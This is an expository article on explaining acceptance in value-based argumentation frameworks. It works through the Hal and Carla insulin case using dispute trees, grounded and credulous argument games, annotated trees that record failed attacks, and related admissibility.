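# Explaining why an argument wins in value-based argumentation: dispute trees, argument games and minimal explanations

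## What has to be explained: arguments, values and audiences

Value-based argumentation is a branch of formal argumentation, the field of logic and computer science that studies which arguments in a dispute a person can reasonably accept. It deals with disputes in which people agree on what the arguments are and which of them conflict, but reach different conclusions because they rank the values at stake differently. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, introduced the approach in 2002. Its models compute which arguments a person with a given ranking can accept. A *dialectical explanation* shows why a model produced its result by setting out the attacks on an argument and the replies to them, as a tree, a game between two players or a small set of arguments.

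Much of the early literature uses the same example. Hal has diabetes, and an accident for which he is not to blame leaves him without insulin. He will soon fall into a coma, so he hurries to the home of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe Carla compensation? Jules Coleman discussed the case in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), George Christie disagreed with him in 2000, and Bench-Capon (2003) turned their disagreement into a small formal model in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*.

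Suppose a judge finds that Hal was justified. Carla will want to know how the judge dealt with her objection that he took her property. The judge may have thought that Hal could answer it by paying her back, or that it needed no answer because a life outweighs property. The verdict is the same in both cases, but only in the first would it help Carla to ask whether Hal has any money. Bench-Capon says of courts in general that a judge who prefers one sound argument to another owes the parties, fellow judges and the public a further argument for that preference.

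### Arguments and attacks

The formal groundwork predates the treatment of values. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defined an *argumentation framework* as a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation between them. If (X, Y) is in the relation, X counts against Y. Dung deliberately ignored the content and internal structure of the arguments, which leaves an attack graph with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

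He used this graph to define when someone can hold a set of arguments together. A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it or itself. An argument is *acceptable with respect to* a set S if S defends it, meaning that S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks it. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. Someone who holds an admissible set does not contradict herself and can answer every attack on her arguments.

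A framework usually has many admissible sets, always including the empty set, so a further rule has to select among them. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The *grounded extension* is more cautious. It is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, one can build it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding every argument that the set so far defends, until there are no more to add.

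The two can differ, as Dung illustrates with the Nixon diamond. One argument concludes that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, another that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and each attacks the other. There are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and the grounded extension is empty. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) observe in *Value-based Argumentation* that a reasoner who uses preferred extensions may believe either side but has no reason to choose one over the other. More information might settle what Nixon believes, but there may be no further fact to settle what somebody ought to do.

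### Values and audiences

Bench-Capon found a reason to choose in the work of Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher who had studied legal argument and wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman held that people who oppose each other over a decision usually differ over such things as which ends count and what the values mean, and that neither side has usually made a mistake in logic. He also held that an argument is always addressed to an audience, so whether it is acceptable depends partly on who is listening. Bench-Capon gives the example of a dispute about taxes, in which one side wants to raise them to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree that the policies would have the promised effects and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still disagree because they rank the two values differently.

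A *value-based argumentation framework*, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩, adds values and audiences to Dung's pair of arguments and attacks. The arguments and attacks stay as they were, except that no argument may attack itself. V is a set of values, val gives each argument one value from V (its value label), and P is the set of possible audiences. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) defines it as a set of comparisons of the form "v ranks above w" that never puts v above w and w above v, whether directly or through intermediate values. The set may leave some pairs of values unranked. An audience that ranks every pair is a *specific audience*.

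Now attack and defeat separate. For a given audience,

X *defeats* Y if and only if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X).

The definition favours the attacker. An attack fails only when the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument strictly higher than the attacker's. It succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has not compared the two values. *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) still uses the same clause, for audiences with complete rankings. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, Sarah cannot afford her holiday if she buys a new car, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. The attack fails for Sarah, who prefers the holiday and can make do with her old car, but it succeeds for Jeremy, who loves cars.

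Once the audience is fixed, removing the failed attacks from the attack graph gives the defeat graph for that audience. Dung's definitions apply to it unchanged, with "defeats" in place of "attacks". This is convenient for computing but awkward for explaining, because the defeat graph omits the failed attacks and the ranking that made them fail.

An audience can therefore accept an argument together with its attacker. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon's first paper on the subject, gives the example of two people arguing about income tax. The one who favours equality can grant that enterprise deserves its reward, but not at the expense of equality. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe this attitude as "even though y, I will accept x".

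### The case of Hal and Carla under two rankings

Bench-Capon's model of the case has four arguments and two values, life and property.

- A (life): Hal was justified, since a person may use the property of others to save his life.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe the property rights of another.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- D (life): Even if Hal were too poor to pay, he should be allowed to take the insulin, because no one should die of poverty.

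B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The first three arguments give Coleman's view of the case. With only those three, nothing attacks C, and C defeats B under any ranking of values because both are labelled "property". Every audience therefore accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. Christie did not want to insist on payment. He added D, reasoning that if a poor Hal would owe nothing, a Hal with money should owe nothing either.

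With two values there are two complete rankings, and the three attacks fare as follows.

| Attack | Attacker's value against target's value | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | property against life | fails | succeeds |
| C on B | property against property | succeeds | succeeds |
| D on C | life against property | succeeds | fails |
| **Accepted arguments** | | A, B, D | A, C, D |

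For the audience that ranks life first, B's attack on A fails, so nothing defeats A. Nothing attacks D, and D defeats C, the only attacker of B. The audience therefore accepts A, B and D. It agrees that infringing property rights is wrong but still holds that Hal was justified.

For the audience that ranks property first, B defeats A, but C defends A by defeating B. D's attack on C fails, so C stands. This audience accepts A, C and D.

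The two accepted sets come from the same attack graph but point to different actions. Bench-Capon and colleagues say that when an accepted set contains conflicting recommendations, one should act on the *effective* arguments, those that do not fail in any of their attacks. In the set containing A, B and D, the effective arguments are A and D, because B's attack on A fails. Hal may therefore take the insulin and owes nothing, which is Christie's position. In the set containing A, C and D, the effective arguments are A and C, because D's attack on C fails. Hal may therefore take the insulin but must pay, which is Coleman's position.

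An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it is accepted under every complete ranking. A is objectively acceptable, and so is D, because nothing attacks it. B and C are *subjectively acceptable* because they are accepted under some complete rankings but not others. An argument is *indefensible* if it is accepted under no complete ranking, as B is in Coleman's three-argument version. This definition of subjective acceptability follows Bench-Capon and colleagues. The 2003 paper and the chapter by Atkinson and Bench-Capon require only that an argument be accepted under at least one ranking, which would make A both objectively and subjectively acceptable. The narrower definition is better for explanation because it reserves "subjective" for outcomes that depend on the ranking.

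A is "objectively acceptable" because it wins for everyone who ranks life against property, in whichever order, but it loses for a judge who leaves the two values unranked. She has made no comparison, so all three attacks succeed. D defeats C, which leaves B without an undefeated attacker, and B defeats A. She therefore accepts B and D, and Hal loses. Bench-Capon makes the same point about a framework without values, where adding D would make A indefensible. An explanation for this judge can safely say that A holds as soon as she ranks the values, but it would be wrong to say that A holds "regardless of values".

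A's position is also not typical. Bench-Capon points out that an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. If every argument had its own value, some audience would rank the attacker's value highest, and nothing could then stop the attack. A is objectively acceptable in Hal's case because A and D share one value and B and C share another, so the ranking that lets B's attack succeed also protects C.

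These results also depend on how failed attacks are treated. Under the definition above, a failed attack disappears. Sadowski and Chudziak contrast this with a convention from work on preferences between arguments, in which a blocked attack is reversed, so that the target attacks the attacker. Under that convention, A would attack B for the audience that ranks life first, and that audience would have to give up B and accept only A and D. Hal would still be justified, but the audience could no longer say that he had wronged Carla by saving himself.

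### Why a complete ranking gives one accepted set

The Nixon diamond had two preferred extensions and no basis for choosing between them. Under a complete ranking of the values there is only one preferred extension, provided that the attack graph has no cycle made up entirely of arguments with the same value.

A cycle of three shows how the ranking does its work. Let X carry the value red, and Y and Z the value blue; X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. Without values the only admissible set is the empty one. Rank red first, and Z's attack on X fails, so X stands, defeats Y, and thereby frees Z: the audience accepts X and Z. Rank blue first, and X's attack on Y fails, so Y stands and defeats Z, which can then do nothing to X: the audience accepts X and Y. Either ranking cuts the circle at one point and the rest follows. (X, incidentally, is objectively acceptable, though in Dung's terms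 nothing in the cycle was acceptable at all.)

Bench-Capon's short general proof removes an attack in the same way. By assumption, the arguments in any cycle of attacks carry at least two values. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with the value the audience ranks lowest attacks an argument with a different value. The target's value ranks higher, so the attack fails. Every cycle therefore loses at least one attack, and the defeat graph has no cycles. Dung had already proved that in a framework without endless chains of attackers, which for a finite graph means one without cycles, the grounded extension is also the only preferred one. A cautious reasoner and a bold one therefore accept the same arguments. The accepted set is also *stable*, meaning that it defeats every argument outside it, so anyone explaining why an argument was rejected can point to an accepted argument that defeats it.

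Finding the set is quick. The procedure accepts every argument that nothing defeats, then removes the arguments that these defeat. This may leave other arguments without a defeater, so the two steps repeat until no argument remains. For Hal with life ranked first, the first round accepts A and D and removes C, and the second accepts B. With property first, the first round accepts C and D and removes B, and the second accepts A. Bench-Capon and colleagues state that the running time is proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. That figure is for a single ranking and does not cover examining every possible ranking, which matters when searching for the comparisons that decided an outcome.

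The result has two conditions, and both can fail in practice. The first is that the ranking must be complete. Bench-Capon's 2003 theorem is stated for all audiences, but its proof relies on each cycle having a lowest value, and a partial ranking may not provide one. If two arguments attack each other and the audience has not compared their values, both attacks succeed, which recreates the Nixon diamond. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore restrict the result to specific audiences.

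The other condition is that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Bench-Capon thinks this excludes little of importance, because an odd cycle of that kind amounts to a paradox and an even one to a dilemma that the parties should resolve before they argue about what to do. Disputes of fact are harder to dismiss. He treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest, so that nobody can reject a fact by preferring another value. But if one person says that Carla had plenty of insulin and another denies it, the two arguments attack each other and both have the value fact, so no ranking of life and property will decide between them.

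### What an explanation should name

The computation produces a set of accepted arguments, but the set alone is nearly useless for explaining why A is accepted. A belongs to the set under both rankings, for almost entirely different reasons. A better explanation should name the attacks that succeeded, the attacks that failed, the value comparisons behind both, and a change that would reverse the result.

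Where life ranks first, the explanation of A is short. B attacks A, but the attack fails because life ranks above property. C and D play no part. Where property ranks first, B's attack succeeds, and A survives because C defeats B and D fails to defeat C. Ranking property above life therefore harms A by letting B's attack succeed, but also helps it by making D's attack on C fail. A careful explanation would also record that C defeats B under either ranking, because the two share a value.

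An explanation has to state the value comparisons as well as the attacks. Suppose an explanation of Hal's case claims that B's attack on A failed, D's attack on C failed, and C's attack on B succeeded. Sadowski and Chudziak give a test, linear in the size of the graph, for whether any value ranking could produce such a pattern. Each successful attack becomes the statement "the target's value ranks no higher than the attacker's", and each failed one becomes "the attacker's value ranks strictly lower than the target's". A pattern fails the test if these statements form a circle that contains a strict one. This pattern has no such circle, so it passes. Yet it is impossible with Bench-Capon's labels, because B's attack fails only if life ranks above property, and D's fails only if property ranks above life. The pattern passes because the test does not fix the labels, and other values for the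 four arguments would fit. The contradiction becomes visible only when the explanation states that it ranks life over property for one attack and property over life for the other.

The reversing change is the part that Carla can use. An audience that accepts B because it ranks life first would reject B if it ranked property first. Changing the ranking will not get A rejected, so Carla needs a different change, which depends on the audience. Before a judge who ranks property first, she can attack C. If she shows that Hal will never pay, and C is removed, then B stands and defeats A. Before a judge who ranks life first, removing C would not help her. She would do better to dispute the label on A, if she can, because B would defeat A under this ranking if A were an argument from property. Whether anyone is entitled to relabel an argument depends on where the labels come from.

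She can also bring a new argument. Bench-Capon considers one, F, that Hal endangered Carla's own life by using her insulin. F carries the value life and attacks A. C attacks F, because Carla is in no danger if she has been properly compensated. A judge who ranks life first must now reject A, because F carries the same value as A and C's attack on F fails. A judge who ranks property first still accepts A, since C defeats both B and F, so Hal's appeal to life now succeeds only with an audience that ranks life second. If Carla in fact had insulin to spare, F is defeated for every audience, and A is again acceptable under both rankings.

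## Building the tree or playing the game, and keeping the failed attacks in it

An explanation that sets out attacks and replies is usually a *dispute tree*. *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (Fan and Toni, 2015) defines it for Dung's frameworks, where every attack succeeds. Each node holds one argument and belongs either to the *proponent*, who defends the argument being explained, or to the *opponent*, who attacks it.

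1. The root is a proponent node with the argument to be explained.
2. Below a proponent node with argument X, there is one opponent node for every argument that attacks X.
3. Below an opponent node with argument Y, there is at most one proponent node, with an argument that attacks Y.
4. The tree has no other nodes.

The opponent therefore raises every objection, while the proponent needs only one answer to each. In Fan and Toni's example, someone picks a student residence in London over two hotels. "Why not the John Howard?" has two answers, that it is not quiet and that it is not cheap. "Why not the Ritz?" also has two, that it is not cheap and that it is fully booked. Each tree uses one answer to each question, so the same choice has four different trees.

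A tree of this kind proves its root acceptable if every opponent node has a reply and no argument appears on both sides. Fan and Toni call it an *admissible dispute tree* and rely on a theorem by Dung, Mancarella and Toni that the proponent's arguments in such a tree form an admissible set, and that every argument in an admissible set has such a tree. The proponent's arguments defend one another because each of their attackers appears in the tree with a reply. They cannot conflict, because if one attacked another, it would also appear as an opponent's objection and so be on both sides. Conversely, a proponent who starts with an argument from an admissible set can take every reply from that set.

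The rules allow a tree to go on forever. Fan and Toni describe an objection with three possible answers, two of which attack each other. If the proponent uses either of these two, the opponent objects with the other, the proponent repeats the same answer, and the exchange never ends. The third answer has no attackers, so using it finishes the tree at once.

An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when it has a finite tree in which every objection has a reply. The branches of such a tree end in arguments that nothing attacks, and these support the arguments above them, level by level, up to the root. *Web-based Argumentation* (2016) describes a program that draws dispute trees and tests for grounded acceptance by checking whether the tree is finite. The program records the arguments it has visited to detect endless branches.

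### The grounded game and the credulous game

The same reasoning can take the form of a game. Modgil and Caminada (2009), in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, let the proponent open with the argument under test, after which the players take turns attacking each other's last move. They call one such sequence a *dispute*, and a player who cannot answer loses it. The loser may go back to an earlier move and try something else. (They use "dispute tree" for the tree of all possible disputes, which is much larger than Fan and Toni's.)

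Which arguments the players may repeat depends on the kind of acceptance the game tests. The *credulous* game tests whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension.

| | Grounded game | Credulous preferred game |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent may play | any attacker of the last move | any attacker of the last move that the opponent has not yet used in this dispute |
| The proponent may play | any attacker of the last move that the proponent has not yet used in this dispute | any attacker of the last move, including a repeated one, that does not attack itself or conflict with the proponent's earlier moves in this dispute |
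| A winning strategy proves | membership of the grounded extension | membership of some preferred extension |

The grounded game bars the proponent from repeating arguments because a grounded argument may not depend on itself for its defence. The grounded extension is built in stages, and arguments from earlier stages defend each argument added. A proponent who always replies with an argument from an earlier stage never needs to repeat one and eventually reaches an argument that nothing attacks. Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, similarly show that in a more conversational game, an argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

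Preferred extensions are less strict because an argument may help to defend itself. If two arguments attack each other, either can answer the other each time. The proponent may therefore repeat arguments, but the opponent may not, which stops the dispute from running forever. This approach goes back to Vreeswijk and Prakken's *Credulous and Sceptical Argument Games for Preferred Semantics* (2000), which also gives a game for testing whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension, but only for frameworks whose preferred extensions are also stable. Value-based frameworks meet that condition under a complete ranking of the values if every cycle of attacks includes at least two values.

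Both games are *sound* and *complete* for finite frameworks, meaning that the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument if and only if the argument is accepted in the relevant sense. In the credulous game, the proponent's arguments across the whole strategy must also be conflict-free.

### Why one won dialogue is not enough

A *winning strategy* gives the proponent a reply to every objection the opponent is allowed to make, a reply to every objection to that reply, and so on, so that the proponent wins every dispute in it. Winning one dispute proves much less, because the opponent may have picked the wrong objection.

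Suppose a judge ranks property above life, and two arguments attack Hal's claim A that he was justified. B is that it is wrong to infringe property rights, and F is that he endangered Carla's life. C, the promise of compensation, answers B, but nobody has said it answers F. If the opponent plays B, the proponent replies with C and wins. But the opponent could have played F, which the proponent cannot answer. A is therefore not acceptable, even though a transcript of the first dispute would look like a successful defence.

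Winning every dispute separately is also not always enough in the credulous game. Suppose that P and Q both attack Z, that only X attacks P and only Y attacks Q, and that X and Y attack each other. When the opponent challenges Z with P, the proponent answers with X. The opponent plays Y, the proponent repeats X, and the opponent may not play Y again. When the opponent challenges Z with Q, the proponent answers with Y and wins in the same way. The proponent has won both disputes, but only by relying on X in one and Y in the other, and X and Y cannot be accepted together. The credulous game therefore needs a check for conflicts across the whole strategy. Modgil and Caminada show that the grounded game needs no such check, because its opponent may play any attacker.

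Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, finds it odd that winning a discussion proves so little, since in everyday life people try to convince each other in one conversation. He describes a different game for preferred acceptance, in which one win is enough. The defender claims to accept an argument, and the questioner asks why the defender rejects one of its attackers. The defender must answer the latest question, but the questioner may return to any earlier claim and raise another attacker, though never the same one twice. The questioner wins if the defender has no answer, or if the same argument ends up both accepted and rejected. The defender wins only when no questions are left, so a won discussion covers every objection. In the example above, the defender answers P with X and Q with Y. The questioner then points out that X attacks Y, so the defender would have to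 reject X after accepting it, which is a contradiction.

Caminada's game also avoids the exponential growth that can occur in trees. Suppose an argument has two attackers, one argument answers both, that argument has two attackers with a common answer, and so on. Each step adds three arguments to the graph but doubles the number of branches in the tree. In the game, the questioner raises each attacker only once, so the discussion has one opening move and two moves for each rejected argument. Making the discussion as short as possible is still computationally hard, because even checking that no shorter defence exists is coNP-complete.

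### Where the two games agree and where they part

When the defeat graph has no cycles, the grounded and credulous games give the same result. An argument can appear twice in one dispute only if a chain of defeats leads from it back to itself, so without cycles neither ban on repetition takes effect. The opponent can then play any attacker in either game, which also rules out conflicts within a winning strategy. So if the values are completely ranked and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, either game can be used.

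Doubtful facts can violate that condition. Bench-Capon adds two arguments to Hal's case: G, that Carla has plenty of insulin, and H, that she does not. G attacks F, and G and H attack each other. Both G and H have the value fact, which every audience ranks highest.

Suppose the audience ranks life above property, and the players may use only attacks that succeed for that audience. The proponent opens with A. B's attack on A fails, so the opponent plays F. C's attack on F fails too, so the proponent can only play G, and the opponent replies with H. In the grounded game, the proponent cannot repeat G and loses. In the credulous game, the proponent repeats G, the opponent cannot repeat H, and the proponent wins. A is in one of the two preferred extensions but not in the grounded extension.

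The credulous win is unlikely to persuade Carla, because she can believe H. Bench-Capon lets the person who needs persuading, but not the person defending the claim, settle doubtful facts in whatever way suits her. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* builds a similar distinction into the rules of a game. The game judges questions of fact by the grounded standard and questions of action by the credulous one, and it is sound and complete for that combination.

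In a shorter version of the credulous game, the opponent may not play an argument that the proponent's arguments already attack. The verdicts stay the same, but a correct proof can then be a poor explanation. The dispute about Hal ends after A, F and G because G attacks H, so Carla would see the claim that she had plenty of insulin but not that anyone had disputed it. Modgil and Caminada say that such a proof does not fully explain acceptance, because it does not show how the proponent's argument survives its attacker.

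### What disappears when the tree uses the defeat graph

The literature on trees and games assumes a single graph, but a value-based framework has two. The attack graph contains every recorded attack, and the defeat graph contains only the attacks that succeed for a given audience. The theorems apply directly to the defeat graph, so it is the obvious choice. Here, a *plain tree* is a dispute tree built on the defeat graph.

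For the four-argument version of Hal's case with life ranked first, the plain tree for A consists of A alone. B's attack on A fails, so it is not in the defeat graph and the opponent has no move. The tree is a complete and correct proof, but it is misleading as an explanation because D, the argument that no one should die of poverty, also has a one-node tree, and nobody attacked D at all. Carla did object to A, and the judge dismissed her objection because a life outweighs property, but neither the objection nor the ranking appears in A's tree.

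Ignoring the values and using the attack graph as it stands would let the opponent answer C with D, and A would then lose even though it wins under both complete rankings.

The loss is clearer in a larger version of the case, which adds F, which C attacks, and E. E is the argument that poverty is no defence for theft, and that people who steal food because they are starving still face prosecution. Its value is property. It attacks D, and A attacks it. Bench-Capon introduces E as something an opponent of Christie might say to insist on compensation, then shows why it does not help. If life is ranked first, E's attack on D fails. If property is ranked first, the attack succeeds, but C can already resist D without E.

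Here is how the seven attacks fare with property ranked first.

| Attack | Attacker's value against target's value | Result | In the plain tree for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on A | property against life | succeeds | yes |
| F on A | life against life | succeeds | yes |
| C on B | property against property | succeeds | yes |
| C on F | property against life | succeeds | yes |
| D on C | life against property | fails | no |
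| E on D | property against life | succeeds | no |
| A on E | life against property | fails | no |

Nothing defeats C or E, so both are accepted. E defeats D, and C defeats both of A's attackers, B and F, so A is accepted too. The plain tree for A has five nodes: A at the root, B and F below it, and C below each of them. This tree makes it look as if compensation settled everything, and it doesn't show that anyone argued that Hal should not have to pay.

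The plain tree also doesn't show that the audience had to rank any values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the target's value higher, so all four attacks in the tree would succeed even for a judge who had never compared life with property. But no argument in the framework, including A, is acceptable to that judge. For her, all seven attacks succeed. To defend A, she needs C against B and F, and E against D, but A attacks E, so she would also need an argument against A itself.

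If D were not in the framework, C would have no attackers, so she would accept A without ranking the values. The plain tree leaves out D, which is the reason an audience has to rank property above life rather than merely not rank life above property. In general, all failed attacks, and only failed attacks, are evidence that an audience prefers one value to another.

### The annotated tree

We can fix this by building the tree on the attack graph and checking each attack against the audience's ranking. We call the result an *annotated tree*. Its rules stay as close as possible to the ordinary ones.

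1. Start with a proponent node for the argument to be explained.
2. Below each proponent node, add an opponent node for every recorded attack on its argument, whether or not the attack succeeds.
3. Beside each attack, write the two values, how the audience compares them, and whether the attack succeeds or fails as a result.
4. Add nothing below an attack that fails.
5. Below an attack that succeeds, add one proponent node with an argument that defeats the attacker, and write the comparison beside that reply too.
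6. Do not let the proponent use an argument that also appears as a successful objection.

With property ranked first, this is the annotated tree for A in the six-argument version.

- **A** (life)
  - **B** (property) attacks A and succeeds: property ranks above life.
    - **C** (property) attacks B and succeeds: same value.
      - **D** (life) attacks C and fails: property ranks above life.
  - **F** (life) attacks A and succeeds: same value.
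    - **C** (property) attacks F and succeeds: property ranks above life.
      - **D** (life) attacks C and fails: property ranks above life.

This tree has seven nodes, the five from the plain tree and two copies of D. Carla can now see that someone opposed compensation by appealing to the value of life, and that the objection failed because this judge ranks property above life. E is still missing, because the proponent does not need to answer an attack that has already failed.

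Bench-Capon's results agree with this one. In the version with G and H, he lists A, C and E as accepted when property is ranked first, whichever of the two factual claims holds. When life is ranked first and H holds, he lists B, D, F and H, but E should be there too, because F defeats A, its only attacker. The omission doesn't affect the result for A, which is rejected in that case.

The annotated tree proves exactly as much as the plain one. Removing the failed attacks gives the plain tree, and adding them back restores the annotated one, so the theorem about admissible dispute trees still applies. Each failed attack adds only one node, with nothing below it, but some arguments have dozens of failed attackers, and their trees need pruning.

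Rule 6 is weaker than the ordinary rule that no argument may appear on both sides. An audience can accept an argument whose attack has failed, so the proponent must be free to use that argument elsewhere in the tree. Suppose the opponent objects in one branch that it is wrong to infringe property rights, and the objection fails against an argument from life. The proponent can still use that objection in another branch, against another argument from property. The ordinary rule would forbid this and could rule out a sound defence.

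Anyone can check an annotated tree by following the values down a branch. Under a complete ranking, a successful attacker never ranks lower than its target, so the values stay level or rise along a series of successful attacks. If a branch leaves a value and later returns to it, the attack that brings it back must fail. In the tree above, both branches move from life to property, so D, which carries the value life, cannot succeed against C. When Bench-Capon tests whether an argument is acceptable under every complete ranking, he uses this fact to stop following a line of attack as soon as an earlier value returns. The same fact explains how Christie could introduce D against compensation without endangering A.

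D is worth including in the annotated tree even if it can never change A's status under a complete ranking. A judge does not always have a complete ranking, and for a judge who has compared no values, D decides the outcome. D also matters to the parties, because the success of its attack on C determines whether C stands, and C is the argument for making Hal pay.

### Whether the missing attacks can be recovered

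The plain tree leaves out the failed attacks, but anyone who has the framework can recover them. The framework contains every attack, every value label and the ranking, so one pass through the list of attacks is enough to compare the attack graph with the defeat graph, find the failed attacks and look up why each one failed. One could therefore argue that the plain tree is a summary and conceals nothing.

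The reply is correct for people who have the whole framework, and partly correct for those who have everything except the ranking. If they know that B attacks A and see that the attack is missing from the defeat graph, they can infer that the audience ranks life above property. They may not be able to reconstruct the rest of the ranking, because several rankings can produce the same defeat graph, as Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) point out in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. If the order of two values makes no difference to any attack, they cannot infer that order from the graph, but it also did not affect the outcome for this audience.

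Someone who has only the defeat graph often can't tell whether a defeat depended on a preference. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, prove that a set of attacks together with a preference order produces exactly one defeat graph, but that the same defeat graph usually has several possible origins. In their two-argument example, X defeats Y. This could be because X attacks Y and the two are equally strong, or because X and Y attack each other and Y's attack fails because X is preferred. Somebody made a choice only in the second case, but both cases produce the same defeat graph.

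Carla is in an even weaker position, since she receives only a tree, which may cover just part of the defeat graph. In an example from Lisowski and colleagues, experts on a panel deciding whether to ban diesel cars may want to show someone like Carla how they see the arguments and attacks without revealing how they rank the values. They can do this only if nobody else knows the original attacks and labels. Otherwise every missing attack reveals one of an expert's preferences.

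The objection about concealment therefore applies to the plain tree as an explanation, but not to the defeat graph as a method of computation. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules are hardly explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic", and that an explanation has to give details and reasons that its recipient can use. An explanation falls short of this if the recipient must first obtain the framework and rerun the comparison.

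Dauphin and Satoh use dialogue games to list every minimal set of attacks whose removal gets an argument into some preferred extension. For A in the four-argument version, there are two such sets, one containing only B's attack on A and the other only D's attack on C. B's attack fails when life is ranked first, and D's fails when property is ranked first. Each ranking therefore gets A accepted by removing a single attack, the one that the plain tree omits.

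### Deleting a failed attack or reversing it

So far, failed attacks have dropped out of the defeat graph, so an audience can accept an argument together with its attacker. Bench-Capon's definitions allow this by counting a set as conflict-free for an audience even if one member attacks another, provided that the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's.

Critics can object that an attack represents a conflict, which remains after the values are ranked. If two arguments cannot both be right, preferring one is a reason to give up the other. The convention of reversing failed attacks, which Sadowski and Chudziak describe, fits this reasoning. In the four-argument version, its only effect is that the audience no longer accepts one of the objections, and Hal is still justified under both rankings.

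In the six-argument version with property ranked first, Hal is justified if failed attacks are removed, but not if they are reversed. The two failed attacks are D's on C and A's on E. Reversing D's attack doesn't affect the result, because it makes C defeat D, which E already defeated. Reversing A's attack makes E defeat A. Only A attacked E, so nothing now defeats E and the proponent has no reply. The accepted set shrinks from A, C and E to C and E.

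Deletion does not make A entirely secure either. A stays in the accepted set, but its attack on E fails, so it is not one of the effective arguments that Bench-Capon and colleagues advise acting on when recommendations conflict.

The annotated tree is therefore incomplete, because it records failed attacks on the proponent's arguments but not failed attacks by them. A's attack on E is missing from the seven nodes, although it decides whether A is effective and, if failed attacks are reversed, whether A is accepted at all. An easy fix is to list these attacks beneath the tree, each with the comparison that blocked it, as in "A attacks E and fails because property ranks above life." An explanation that uses reversal must also mark which defeats came from reversed attacks. Otherwise a reader would think someone had raised E as an objection to A.

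Deleting a failed attack and reversing it give different results only when the attack is one-way. If X and Y attack each other and X ranks higher, Y's attack fails. Deleting it leaves X defeating Y, and reversing it just duplicates X's attack on Y. Kaci and van der Torre use deletion throughout. Their main example, about someone who wants to watch a football match the night before an exam, never leads to a conflict among accepted arguments because every attack in it is mutual. The argument for watching and the argument for studying attack each other, so whichever is preferred defeats the other.

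Deletion is also safe for disputes of fact in Bench-Capon's model. All factual arguments have the same value, so attacks between them never fail. No audience can therefore accept both that Carla had plenty of insulin and that she did not.

For one-way attacks, the right convention depends on what the attack means. A is the argument that a person may use the property of others to save his life, and E is the argument that poverty is no defence for theft. A judge could consistently believe both, since Hal acted from medical necessity and not because he was poor. Reversal would make her give up A because of an objection that nobody raised, so deletion works better here. Where two arguments really are incompatible, it is better to record the attack in both directions from the start. The parties can then see the incompatibility in the framework and dispute it, and the choice of convention no longer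 matters.

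## Cutting the explanation down to the arguments that matter

A tree that shows every attack can become too long to read. The list of accepted arguments is shorter, but it explains poorly because some of them don't help defend the argument in question. In the six-argument version of Hal's case with property ranked first, the judge accepts A, C and E. E doesn't help A, because it defeats only D, whose attack on C fails anyway. In the four-argument version with life ranked first, the judge accepts A, B and D, so the list would give B, Carla's objection to A, as part of the reason for accepting A.

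Borg and Bex (2024) raise the same problem in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*. If someone asks why an argument is acceptable and is told that it belongs to three of the four preferred extensions, she learns how the definition applies but not which arguments made it acceptable.

### Keeping only the arguments that defend

Fan and Toni (2014), in *On Computing Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, proposed *related admissibility* to leave the idle arguments out. It relies on a broad sense of "defends". X defends Y if

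1. X is Y itself, or
2. X attacks an attacker of Y, or
3. X defends some argument that defends Y.

A set is *related admissible* if it is admissible and every argument in it defends the same member, called the topic. An explanation of A is a related admissible set with A as its topic. An argument therefore has an explanation exactly when it belongs to some admissible set.

The example is again the choice between the student residence and the two London hotels. The letters below refer to that example, not to Hal's case.

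- A: Choose the student residence.
- B: Why not the John Howard?
- C: Why not the Ritz?
- D: The John Howard is not quiet.
- E: The Ritz is not cheap, and neither is the John Howard.
- F: The Ritz is fully booked.
- G: London has good public transport.

B and C attack A. D and E attack B, and E and F attack C. G is true and acceptable, but it defends only itself, so no explanation of A contains it. That leaves five explanations: {A, E}, {A, D, F}, {A, D, E}, {A, E, F} and {A, D, E, F}.

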